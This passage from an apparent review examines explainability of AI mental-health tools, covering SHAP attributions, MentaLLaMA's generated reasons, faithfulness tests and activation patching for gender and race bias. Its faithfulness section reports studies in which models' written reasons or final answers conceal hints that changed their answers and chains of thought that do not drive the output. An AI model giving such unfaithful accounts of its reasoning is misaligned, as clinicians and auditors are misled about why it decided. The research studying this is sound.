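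Hatherley and colleagues think that Rudin and other critics underrate after-the-fact explanations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and a clinician may likewise learn from an approximate explanation how changing the input would change a tool's output. They suggest combining such explanations with information about the tool's design, training data and known weaknesses. They also argue that opacity creates different problems that need different solutions. For example, a clinician who disagrees with a tool needs a way to resolve the disagreement, while someone checking for discrimination needs to know whether bias affected the output.

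### The drug analogy

Lithium is a common example in this debate because psychiatrists have prescribed it as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, although nobody is sure how it works. The mechanisms of paracetamol and many antidepressants are also partly or wholly unclear. Treatments based on convincing theories, however, have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

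Critics of the analogy between drugs and models argue that trial results carry over to new settings better for drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote one author who notes that a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images ungradable.

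Language-model tools can fail in further ways. A company can update its model after the trial, whereas lithium stays the same. People find new ways to say things, so a tool trained on older posts may not recognise "unalive", a word people use to get discussions of suicide past social media filters. A tool may also work well overall but fail for a group whose speech or writing was rare in its training data.

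Another author in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that doctors at least know their own reasons for prescribing lithium. A doctor can decide against it because few people of the patient's age or ethnicity took part in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician could make the same comparison with a tool's training data if the developer has described it. They add that a wrong output can still come with a rational-looking explanation. Their reply is a good argument for transparency, but it depends on demographic details that Bleuze and colleagues found most papers leave out.

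Cinà and colleagues reject the analogy for a different reason. In medicine, clinicians need to understand some technologies better than others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because its users have to control the ways it can fail. Cinà and colleagues also regard ignorance of how a drug works as a gap to close, not a standard for new technology.

Defenders of the analogy can answer that monitoring would deal with most of these differences. Lithium's harmful dose, for example, is close to its useful one, but doctors manage the danger with regular blood tests, which do not require knowing how the drug stabilises mood. A clinic could similarly lock the version of a tool it uses, retest it after every update and compare its error rates between groups. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations but also call for detailed surveillance of tools on the market.

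Monitoring is difficult, however. Suppose that 10 of the clinic's 100 depressed people speak English as a second language, and that an update cuts the tool's sensitivity for them from 80% to 40%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 76%, which could easily happen by chance. Checking those 10 people separately would show about four flagged instead of eight, which is still weak evidence. The clinic would also have to interview a sample of the people the tool did not flag to find cases it had missed. If the tool correctly flags someone as at risk of suicide and the clinic prevents the suicide, the flag looks like a false alarm.

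Pooling results from 100 such clinics would solve the problem of small numbers. The tool would then flag about 400 of 1,000 depressed second-language speakers instead of 800, a difference too large to put down to chance. An explanation might help developers find out why, but they would still need the error rates to know how serious the problem was. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, regards opacity as a problem insofar as it makes a model less able to work in new settings or undermines the decisions clinicians make with it. On that view, the need for explanations depends partly on how good the monitoring is.

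### Opaque clinicians

Another objection is that psychiatrists are opaque too. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) describes the human brain as a black box and notes how easily people rationalise their decisions afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues add that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence, and see no clear reason to hold explanations of a model to a higher standard. *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts opaque models with clinicians who can justify a diagnosis through transparent reasoning. The objection weakens this contrast, because the reasons a psychiatrist gives may not be the ones that led her to the diagnosis.

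The usual reply, which *AI in Cardiac Imaging* also makes, is that people can question the psychiatrist about her decision. Suppose she says she wants to detain a man because he lives alone, and his sister then offers to stay with him. If the psychiatrist does not reconsider, her colleagues can suspect that living alone was not the real reason. Hatherley and colleagues give the similar example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about his own role. The lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change his decision.

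Auditors can run a version of this test on a tool by changing "lives alone" to "lives with his sister" and scoring the note again. Their version is better in one respect, because they can repeat it on a thousand other notes, which is more than any psychiatrist would agree to do. But this shows only how the score responds to the changes they try. The psychiatrist can also consider facts that nobody wrote down, such as the sister's own poor health, and say how they affect the assessment.

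Responsibility is harder to transfer to a tool. A psychiatrist has reason to be careful because a tribunal can overrule her and a regulator can take away her licence. A model faces neither consequence, and Rudin argues that the company that profits from it may not have to answer for individual predictions either. According to *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026), professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, which becomes ethically strained when they cannot realistically question its outputs. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (2026) reports that clinicians struggle to justify decisions when they cannot understand how a model works.

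Some ethicists in Freyer and colleagues' review think that clinicians can be responsible without explanations. A clinician who doubts an output can ask a colleague for a second opinion or give her own reasons for overruling it, and good evidence that a tool is reliable may justify relying on it. The argument from reliability looks weak when a tool that predicts suicide is used to help decide whether to detain a patient, since most suicide flags are wrong. But a psychiatrist who interviews the patient and writes down her own grounds for detaining him is not relying on the flag alone. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability equate using an unexplained tool with letting it decide.

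### A strong claim and a weak one

People who call for explainability do not always say how much they would require. A strong claim is that nobody should use a tool unless it explains each prediction. A weaker claim is that developers and auditors must be able to inspect the model, even if clinicians never see an explanation. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that mental health language models be "transparent and capable of explanation", which fits either claim. When language models assess people, they rate a lack of transparency or explainability as a medium risk and inaccurate or harmful output as a higher one.

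The strong claim requires explanations that are faithful for every patient and that a clinician can use in the time available, so the doubts Ghassemi and colleagues raised about individual cases apply to it directly. It would also keep a tool without such explanations out of clinics even if excellent trials supported the tool, which London objects to. The claim is most attractive for decisions such as compulsory treatment, where patients can reasonably expect an account of everything that counted against them.

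Much of this criticism does not apply to the weak claim. Auditors can look for patterns across thousands of cases, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept as a reasonable use of explanation methods. They also have time to check an explanation by experiment, and neither task requires replacing the model with a less accurate one. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) reports a related concern that opacity can make a chatbot's unexpected results hard to understand and correct.

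However, the effect of the weak claim depends on what counts as inspecting a model. A company that builds its tool on another firm's closed model can send the model text and read its answers, but cannot see its activations. If auditors must be able to look inside, the weak claim rules out many such tools unless the other firm cooperates. If they only have to try different inputs, inspection is hard to distinguish from thorough testing, which London would welcome. Rudin would probably find the weak claim inadequate in either form, since she warns that adding an explanation to an opaque model leaves people with two models to troubleshoot.

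Ethicists remain divided over whether to require explainability. Of the 44 papers in Freyer and colleagues' review, 17 supported a general requirement and 27 opposed one. However, 10 of those 27 stated that the need might depend on context. Only three of the 44 were about psychiatry or behavioural health. Blackman and Veerapen found neither a consensus nor a trend over time in the 34 publications they analysed.

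Papers that make the requirement depend on context often tie it to how far-reaching the decision is. By that standard, a flag may need no explanation if it prompts a nurse to ask a few more questions, but may need one if it contributes to a detention. It is still an open question whether a psychiatrist deciding on detention needs the tool's reasons as well as her own. If the tool's reasons don't reflect how it actually produced the flag, they could make her more confident in a wrong decision.

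## Word attributions and written reasons

A psychiatrist who wants to know why a tool flagged her patient will usually see either the patient's own text, with a score on each word or phrase showing how much it moved the prediction, or a few sentences of reasons written by a language model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) classes both as explanations of a single output. Word scores come from running the model on altered versions of the text, so they reflect its behaviour, but people easily read too much into them. Written reasons are easier to follow but may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

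### How SHAP divides the credit

Many researchers score words with a method called SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from a game theory problem about how to fairly divide a sum that several players earn together. Lloyd Shapley's solution was to imagine the players joining one at a time in random order, and to pay each player the average amount they add to the total when they join. In a text tool, the phrases are the players and the predicted risk is the sum.

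Suppose a message contains phrase A, "haven't slept", and phrase B, "no point any more". The tool predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither phrase, 0.30 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The amount each phrase adds to the predicted risk depends on which phrase is added first.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

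A therefore scores 0.30 and B scores 0.50, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.80. Alone, the phrases add only 0.20 and 0.40, so the remaining 0.20 comes from their combination. Shapley's rule splits that 0.20 equally between them, and a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell that part of each comes from the combination.

For any number of phrases $n$, the score of phrase $i$ is

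$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all phrases, $S$ is any group of phrases without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction from only the phrases in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the phrases in $S$ come before $i$. With two phrases, this fraction is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

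Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley scores have three properties at once. They add up to the difference between the prediction and its starting value, they are zero for absent phrases, and a phrase's score never falls when the model changes so that the phrase contributes more. This is a good argument for dividing credit by Shapley's rule, but it doesn't settle whether a clinician needs to know how the credit is divided.

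Exact scores are seldom practical for text because each extra phrase doubles the number of versions to run through the model. A note with 20 phrases has more than a million. One shortcut is to try a random sample of orderings. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of versions with different phrases missing and fits a linear formula to the predictions, with one weight per phrase. Versions that keep nearly all or almost none of the phrases count most in the fit, so that the phrase weights estimate the Shapley values. For longer inputs, the SHAP software can arrange words into a hierarchy of groups and work down through it. If the hierarchy is balanced, the run time then grows with the square of the number of words.

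### What the scores leave out

All these calculations depend on what replaces a missing phrase in the model's input. The researcher chooses this baseline, which might be a blank or words from other texts. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT model classified as negative. In the ranking that Lu treats as faithful, "confusing" contributed most to the negative classification and "plot" came second. But when "brief" replaced "confusing", the model's probability that the review was negative was 0.03 if "plot" was kept and 0.51 if "practice" replaced it. By that comparison, "plot" seems to make the review much more positive. Lu found that common baselines misranked "plot" and "but" in most cases, although they identified "confusing" as influential.

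*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) studies three ways of applying Shapley's rule to a model, which can give different scores for the same prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows, for a linear model, that one common choice of baseline can give credit to a feature the model never uses because that feature tends to occur with one the model does use. A psychiatrist who sees a score of 0.2 on "fluoxetine" would need to know which version produced it, but tools rarely have room to show this on the screen.

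Even with an agreed baseline, the scores do not show how the prediction would change if the text changed. A second tool might predict 0.10 with neither phrase, 0.40 with A, 0.60 with B and 0.90 with both. Its scores for A and B would also be 0.30 and 0.50. If the patient starts sleeping again and somebody deletes phrase A, the first tool's prediction drops to 0.50 and the second's to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.55, only the second tool would still flag the patient.

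A score of zero can mislead as well. Suppose A raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.30 on its own but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30 when B is present. The two effects cancel and A scores zero, yet deleting A from the message would raise the risk by 0.20.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who has only SHAP scores may do no better than guessing whether the output will rise or fall when a feature changes. They proved this for continuous inputs and expect the same for discrete inputs with more than a few values. A phrase that is either present or absent is an easier case, but the examples above show that the problem can still occur. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on inputs changed to test it. For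 the psychiatrist, this would mean deleting the sentence about sleep and looking at the new prediction.

### Word scores in two suicide-risk systems

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, held a competition in 2024 to find and summarise evidence of a person's suicide risk in their Reddit posts. *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation* describes the two-stage system that Preiss and Chen (2024) entered. They fine-tuned a classifier to sort posts into four levels of risk and used SHAP to pick out the phrases that pushed a post towards the highest level. They joined fragments, so that "feeling" and "hopeless" would become "feeling so hopeless", and discarded phrases with only one meaningful word. The generative model Mistral-7B then turned the phrases into a short summary of the person's emotions, thoughts, social support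 and other risk factors.

The system's recall was 0.850, so its highlights covered most of the evidence that the organisers were looking for. Preiss and Chen also read 136 of the highlights and judged 88% acceptable. But the classifier chose the right level for only 51% of posts, when guessing would have achieved 25%, so highlights can look sensible even when the classifier is often wrong. Some of its errors may come from the labels, because every post inherited its author's overall risk level, even if the post was about something else. On the other hand, the same person's posts could appear in both the training and the test data, which tends to inflate results.

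The summaries also reflect the classifier less closely than they seem to. When there were too many phrases to fit in the prompt, Preiss and Chen kept the longest, which were not necessarily the highest-scoring. They also told Mistral in the prompt that the phrases indicated "depressed or suicidal thoughts", so the summary could hardly cast doubt on the risk level.

Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, want to build more systems of this type. They argue that a chart of SHAP scores is of little use to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation because it is just more data to interpret. They describe a suicide-risk model for clinical notes whose SHAP output goes to a language model, which writes it up in the format of a standard risk assessment. This would be quicker to read, but the language model can make its own mistakes, and a fluent narrative hides the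 doubts about baselines and combinations that apply to the SHAP scores.

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (2025) describes the second system, a classifier for a German crisis text line for young people. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues trained it on 1,011 conversations and tested it on another 337. Three trained raters had read each conversation and agreed whether it showed no suicidality, suicidal thoughts, or "advanced suicidal engagement", which includes considering a method, intending to act or having made an attempt. A language model converted each message into numbers, and another network processed the messages in order and assigned a probability to each category.

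The average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a model based on older word representations. The classifier was best at recognising conversations without suicidality. It detected 72% of conversations in the most serious category, and 69% of its flags for that category were correct. But Thomas and colleagues had repeated some test conversations to make the three categories equally common, so the 69% figure would be lower in a service where advanced suicidality is rarer. They also found that the classifier's probabilities needed recalibrating before use in practice.

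Across the dataset, SHAP linked suicidal thoughts to references to oneself, negation, low self-esteem and isolation. Absolutist language and mentions of lethal methods stood out in the most serious category. Thomas and colleagues say their results are supported by their agreement with earlier research on suicidal language. This agreement makes the explanations more plausible but doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model, which could also have learned other cues.

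To protect privacy, they illustrate individual explanations with invented conversations. In one, a young person says they want to die after a break-up, but that they have no specific plan and would never have the courage. If SHAP gave "plan" a high score, a counsellor glancing at the highlights could mistake it for evidence of a plan. A high score on "no" would not help much, because it would not show whether the model had connected the word with "plan" or had only learned that distressed people use more negatives.

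Sarcasm causes a similar problem. If the app in McCradden and colleagues' example highlighted "jumping off the balcony", the psychiatrist still would not know whether the "brb" before it had affected the model's output. Thomas and colleagues warn that a word's score in one conversation may not apply in the next, because the word's effect depends on its context. They add that scores for individual words may miss effects that build up over several messages. The scores also do not show whether a phrase describes a cause of the illness or a sign of it, as with the bus driver who was signed off work.

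One of the invented conversations contains a misspelling of the German for "broke up", and SHAP gave the misspelled word little importance. Thomas and colleagues first interpret this as evidence that typing errors do not mislead the model, and later as evidence that the model cannot fully capture misspelled language. Either could be true, and running the model again with the spelling corrected would help settle the question.

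### MentaLLaMA and the supply of reasons

A generative model can write out its reasons instead of scoring words. In *MentaLLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) produced an early and influential set of models that do this for social media posts. They took ten existing datasets with labels for conditions such as depression and stress, or for the apparent causes of a person's distress. Almost none of the posts came with a detailed explanation, so experts wrote 35 for each dataset (350 in total), and ChatGPT wrote the rest, about 105,000, using a few of the experts' explanations as examples.

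Yang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the dataset's label for each post, so its task was to justify an existing conclusion. Some of these labels were unreliable because several datasets had based them on rules such as which forum a post appeared in. ChatGPT sometimes wrote that it disagreed with the label. On one Twitter dataset, its responses agreed with the label less than 70% of the time, and experts then revised the disputed cases.

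Yang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the open model LLaMA2 on the results. In the training examples, the label comes before the reasoning. A model that copies this format gives its answer before explaining it, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer. The explanation might still describe what did produce it, but the training didn't reward that and instead taught the models to write what ChatGPT would have written about the post.

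The scoring did not test for faithfulness either. In one automatic check, a separate classifier trained to guess the label from ChatGPT's explanation alone usually succeeded, which shows that the explanations support the right label. Another, BART-score, used a language model to compare new explanations with the experts' or ChatGPT's, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it agrees only moderately with human judgement. Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology also rated 200 of MentaLLaMA's explanations from 0 to 3, and the averages were above 2.2 for consistency, reliability, professionalism and overall quality. In *PIFU*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang object that MentaLLaMA lacks evidence of both plausibility and faithfulness. They are right about faithfulness, but their objection about plausibility seems harsh, because the students' ratings come close to measuring it.

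Writing reasons also coincided with some loss of accuracy. MentalRoBERTa, a classifier with 110 million parameters that gives no reasons, had a higher F1 than the largest MentaLLaMA model, with 13 billion, on all eight datasets for which the paper reports both. The gap was under half a point for loneliness but 17 points on one depression dataset, where MentalRoBERTa scored 69.7 and MentaLLaMA 52.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations on accuracy, because the classifier was fine-tuned separately for each dataset while one MentaLLaMA model handled all ten. MentaLLaMA could also attempt tasks it had not been trained on.

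### Reasons that quote the patient

More recent systems often have to quote passages from the patient's text to support their reasons. A clinician can then at least check whether the patient wrote those words and catch invented evidence.

Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, had mental health professionals mark the signs of depression in 1,017 social media posts and assign them to 12 symptoms. They then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify and explain the signs. The models' explanations included between 45% and 62% of the passages that the professionals had marked. Despite these omissions, GPT-4.1, which scored all the explanations, including its own, gave average scores of at least 4.93 out of 5 for clarity, logic and interpretation.

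Bolegave and Bhattacharya use "faithfulness" to mean the share of marked passages that an explanation quotes, which measures agreement with experts. If a model ignored a marked remark about guilt when making its prediction, a faithful explanation would omit the remark and score lower. The measure also doesn't penalize excessive quoting, so an explanation that repeated the entire post would score 100%.

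*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a clinical format. In its system, one language model asks the 23 questions of a *DSM-5* screening questionnaire and another plays the client. A third retrieves passages from the manual, proposes a diagnosis and cites what the client said for or against each criterion. Citing evidence against the diagnosis is an improvement because it gives a clinician a starting point for challenging it. But all 8,000 conversations were simulated. Ozgun and colleagues measured explainability by having a language model grade the justifications and by applying a readability formula. Neither method can show whether the cited remarks influenced the diagnosis.

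### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

A tool might read a letter about a 60-year-old woman and write, "High risk: she feels hopeless and has given away her dog." Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, describes such a reason as unsound if it cites something that made no difference to the answer, and incomplete if it omits something that did, such as the woman's age or race.

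Researchers can look for unsound reasons by deleting the cited words and running the model again. If $p(x)$ is the predicted risk for the whole letter and $p(x \setminus r)$ the risk without the cited words $r$, the effect of deleting them is

$$p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.35 would suggest that the dog and the hopelessness mattered, especially if deleting the same number of other words changed little. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that this test succeeded outside medicine, on a system that detects unsafe requests to chatbots. The system's confidence that a request was unsafe fell when the passages it had cited were removed, and fell further as more of them were removed. However, deletion can leave a mangled letter unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. And if the letter mentions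 hopelessness three times, deleting one mention may change nothing even though the model relied on it.

Hidden hints are a better way to find incomplete reasons. The researcher asks a question once without a hint and once with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a colleague favours a certain diagnosis. If the model switches to that answer and its reasons never mention the hint, the reasons omit something that changed the outcome. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three closed-source models this way on medical examination questions. Wrong hints reduced accuracy substantially. Two of the models almost never acknowledged the hints, and the third, Claude, did so about half the time. It is not very surprising that models trained to follow instructions also follow hints, but a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could have the same effect.

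Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so unlike MentaLLaMA's explanations, this text can influence the answer. Researchers can also check both the chain of thought and the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on such models, using general rather than medical questions, and found a very large difference between the two texts in three models.

| Model | Mentions the hint while thinking | Mentions it in the answer |
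|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A clinician who saw only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint, but an auditor who could read their reasoning usually would. The percentages call for some caution because they depend on a judgment about what counts as mentioning a hint. In the same study, one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%. They disagreed most about hints that appealed to a user's opinion or to consistency.

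A chain of thought can also mention the right things without affecting the answer. Researchers test this by cutting the chain short or corrupting it. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, describes an early version of this test, in which Lanham and colleagues stopped a model partway through its reasoning and asked for its answer. If that answer usually matches the one the model gives after the full chain, the later steps were probably unnecessary.

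*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) is the largest medical test of this kind, covering 14 models and four sets of medical questions. Corrupting the chain had essentially no effect on accuracy, and models that reasoned step by step did no better than models that answered directly. The study also changed clinically meaningful facts in the questions. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the new fact and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after nearly all of these edits, so the models were mostly not wrong to keep it, but their reasoning left out a change that a doctor would expect to see discussed. A similar failure would occur if the letter were changed so that the woman had lent her dog to a neighbour for the weekend, and the tool still wrote that she had given it away.

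*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a smaller experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed one reasoning step at a time from answers to medical multiple-choice questions. Removing a step changed the answer only about a tenth of the time, and it improved the prediction about as often as it worsened it. This result probably understates how much the reasoning matters as a whole, because if two steps each support the same conclusion, removing either one has no effect, though removing both might.

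Users can also ask a model what change to their input would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found these replies unreliable. Models tended to propose changes so large that they would obviously alter the answer, and smaller changes often failed to alter it. A patient who asks a chatbot what would have led it to a less serious assessment may therefore get a misleading reply.

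Some results are encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a model's explanation of one answer to other models, which then had to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The explanations improved the predictions, so they must have contained some information about the model's behaviour. However, some explanations misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. Luo also reports that a method based on removal made explanations more faithful on two datasets, without retraining the models.

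Almost all of this medical evidence comes from exam questions with a fixed set of answers. Psychiatric notes are longer and vaguer, and it is harder to say which single fact should change the conclusion. The tests would still work on a depression tool, since they only require editing a text and running the model again. Until a developer has run them on a particular tool, a clinician has little basis for treating its written reasons as a record of how it reached the prediction.

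### Models that add up symptoms

Some designs avoid most of these problems by making the last step simple enough to read. In the text-based version of Joyce and colleagues' proposal, a language model rates each of the nine symptoms of depression, $s_1$ to $s_9$, and a formula adds up the ratings:

$$\text{score} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_9 s_9$$

If every weight is 1 and a psychiatrist thinks the rating for guilt should be 1 instead of 3, she knows the total will fall by two points. She still can't see why the language model chose 3, but she can compare the rating with what the patient has told her. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear formula with independent inputs, each Shapley value is just the weight times the difference between the patient's rating and the average rating. Kandala and colleagues describe other readable designs, including one that compares a person's posts with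 typical examples of depressive behaviour and others that build *DSM-5* criteria into a network as logical rules.

An additive formula can be less accurate when symptoms matter more in combination. In the example with phrases A and B, a formula that matched the predictions of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 would give 0.70 for the two phrases together, not 0.90. Kandala and colleagues also consider readable models less capable with complex data. However, they cite a clinical support task in which logistic regression reached 97.3% accuracy and offered the best balance of the methods compared. That result is weak evidence of how logistic regression would perform on therapy transcripts or social media posts.

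Identifying symptoms may lose more accuracy than adding them up. In Bolegave and Bhattacharya's tests, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.63 at identifying symptoms. Their method looked for symptom keywords in the model's explanations, so a model trained to rate symptoms directly might do considerably better. It is still uncertain how much accuracy a symptom-based tool would lose in total. Measuring the loss would require training such a tool and an ordinary classifier on the same people, then comparing their errors on new patients. Rudin's milder rule would require the seller of an opaque tool to make this comparison.

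## Explanations drawn from a model's internal processes

Suppose a hospital deletes every "she", "Mrs" and "female" from a patient's notes before a language model estimates her risk of depression. The model may still infer that she is a woman, perhaps from her medication or a mention of her late husband, and this may affect the estimate. SHAP is little help because it can't score the deleted words, and the model's written reasons may not mention her gender. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations, an approach Atakishiyev and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability.

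To explain a prediction from a model's internal processes, researchers have to show that the model computed some piece of information, such as the patient's sex, and that this information affected the output. The two claims need different experiments. Finding the information is usually easier, and people often take it as proof that the model uses it.

### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build a probe for patients' sex, a researcher could take 1,000 notes about patients whose sex she knows, remove the gendered words, run the notes through the model and save the activations from one layer. She then trains the probe on these activations, without changing the language model. The probe often computes a weighted sum, like the last step of a fine-tuned classifier, but learns its own weights. If it then gets the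 sex right for 95% of patients in new notes, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler method. It averages the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B over descriptions of depression, then subtracts the average over a few cheerful passages. This gives a direction in the space of activations, and a new text scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. At layer 21, these scores separated depressive from non-depressive text with an AUROC of 0.789. However, the non-depressive texts were accounts of happy moments, which makes the test easier than a clinic's task, because a direction that distinguishes depression from joy might not distinguish it from grief or a bad week at work.

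Zhu and colleagues also built separate directions for mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality from 51 excerpts of clinical instruments. In a pilot, the activations for one instrument's excerpts differed from those for all the others, whatever symptom they described, because that instrument used bullet points. Zhu and colleagues then had another language model rewrite every excerpt as ordinary prose about a third person. Otherwise, a direction meant to measure a symptom could have partly measured formatting, the same kind of shortcut that a depression classifier can learn.

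*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that alter activations can yield plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the huge number of comparisons it made. In the case of probes, a random network still preserves information about the words in a note, so the probe may learn to recognise the words itself. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of its success to discount.

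Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Imagine a tool that reduces each note to two activations, where $h_1$ rises with expressions of hopelessness and $h_2$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and then computes

$$\text{score} = 2h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

A probe could read the patient's sex from $h_2$ perfectly, although sex has no effect on the score. In a real model, nobody can simply look for the zero, because the information may be spread over thousands of activations that later layers recombine. There is also good reason to expect unused information, because language models learn by predicting words, and knowing a patient's sex helps to predict whether the next word is "he" or "she", whether or not the model uses it when someone asks about depression.

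### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests whether the information affects the model's answer. The researcher first runs the model on a source text, such as "The patient is Male", and saves the activations at the word "Male". She then runs it on the text under study and records the answer. Finally, she runs that second text again, replacing the activations at a chosen layer and token with the saved ones and letting the later layers run as normal. The text is the same in the last two runs, so any change in the answer must come from the replacement. In the two-number tool, replacing $h_1$ would change the score, but replacing $h_2$ would not.

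Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, began with invented patients. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to describe patients with multiple sclerosis. It made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% in American studies of real patients. To find where the model represented gender, they patched one layer and token at a time and calculated

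$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model calls the patient male before the patch and $p_*$ the probability afterwards. A patch that raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.55 would score 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. The effect was greatest at layer 18, on the last piece of the name of the disease. Patching there at normal strength did not switch the patients' gender, but when Ahsan and colleagues doubled the saved activations, every patient became male. The example they print keeps much the same medical history.

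Activations saved from "prostate" in "prostate cancer" had the same effect. They also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and people in other jobs that the dataset classed as female. OLMo therefore seems to represent maleness in a similar way whether a text states it or a disease implies it. Race was harder to locate, as patches in both early and middle layers affected it. Replacing several neighbouring layers at once generally worked better than replacing one.

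Doubling the activations may make them stronger than any ordinary text would. An effect that appears only at that strength shows what the information can do to an output, which may differ from what it normally does. A patch with no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information at tokens the researcher did not patch.

### Gender, race and predicted depression

Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to test a prediction about mental health. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays in Boston, all of female patients and all containing the word "anxiety". They excluded summaries that mentioned depression, since those patients might already have had it, and summaries about pregnancy and other sex-specific conditions. They had OLMo predict whether each patient was at risk of depression.

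For the gender test, they replaced words such as "female", "Mrs." and "she" with "patient". They then assigned a gender only by patching, with doubled activations from "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female" inserted at the last token of the prompt. For race, they used "The patient is Black" and "The patient is White" and patched a slightly later layer. The difference in predicted risk was

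$$\Delta_{\text{risk}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} (u_i - v_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of summaries. In the gender test, $u_i$ is 1 if the model says that patient $i$ is at risk when patched as female and 0 if it says she is not, and $v_i$ is the answer for the same summary when patched as male. In the race test, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the answers for Black and white. Since each summary serves as its own comparison, differences between the patients' illnesses cannot produce the gap.

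The model's answers can depend on the question's wording, so Ahsan and colleagues repeated the test with four prompts and averaged the results. They also ran a version without patching, in which a single prompt stated the patient's gender or race.

| Gap in predicted risk | Group assigned by patching, average of four prompts | Spread | Group stated in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points | 2.2 | 3.6 points |
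| Black minus white | 8.25 points | 5.8 | 4.3 points |

A gap of 3.5 points means a net 35 more "yes" answers per 1,000 summaries when the patients were female. If 50 of those summaries got a "yes" only when the patient was female and 15 only when the patient was male, the gap would be 3.5 points, but gender would have decided the answer for 65 patients.

The printed sample answers show why an auditor might not want to rely on written reasons. With the male patch, OLMo found no direct indication of risk. With the female patch, it cited anxiety, symptoms of alcohol withdrawal and "her eviction from her apartment". If both answers came from the same summary, as their side-by-side placement suggests, the summary included the eviction in the male case too. A clinician who read only the second answer would see a sensible reason and no sign that gender had affected the result.

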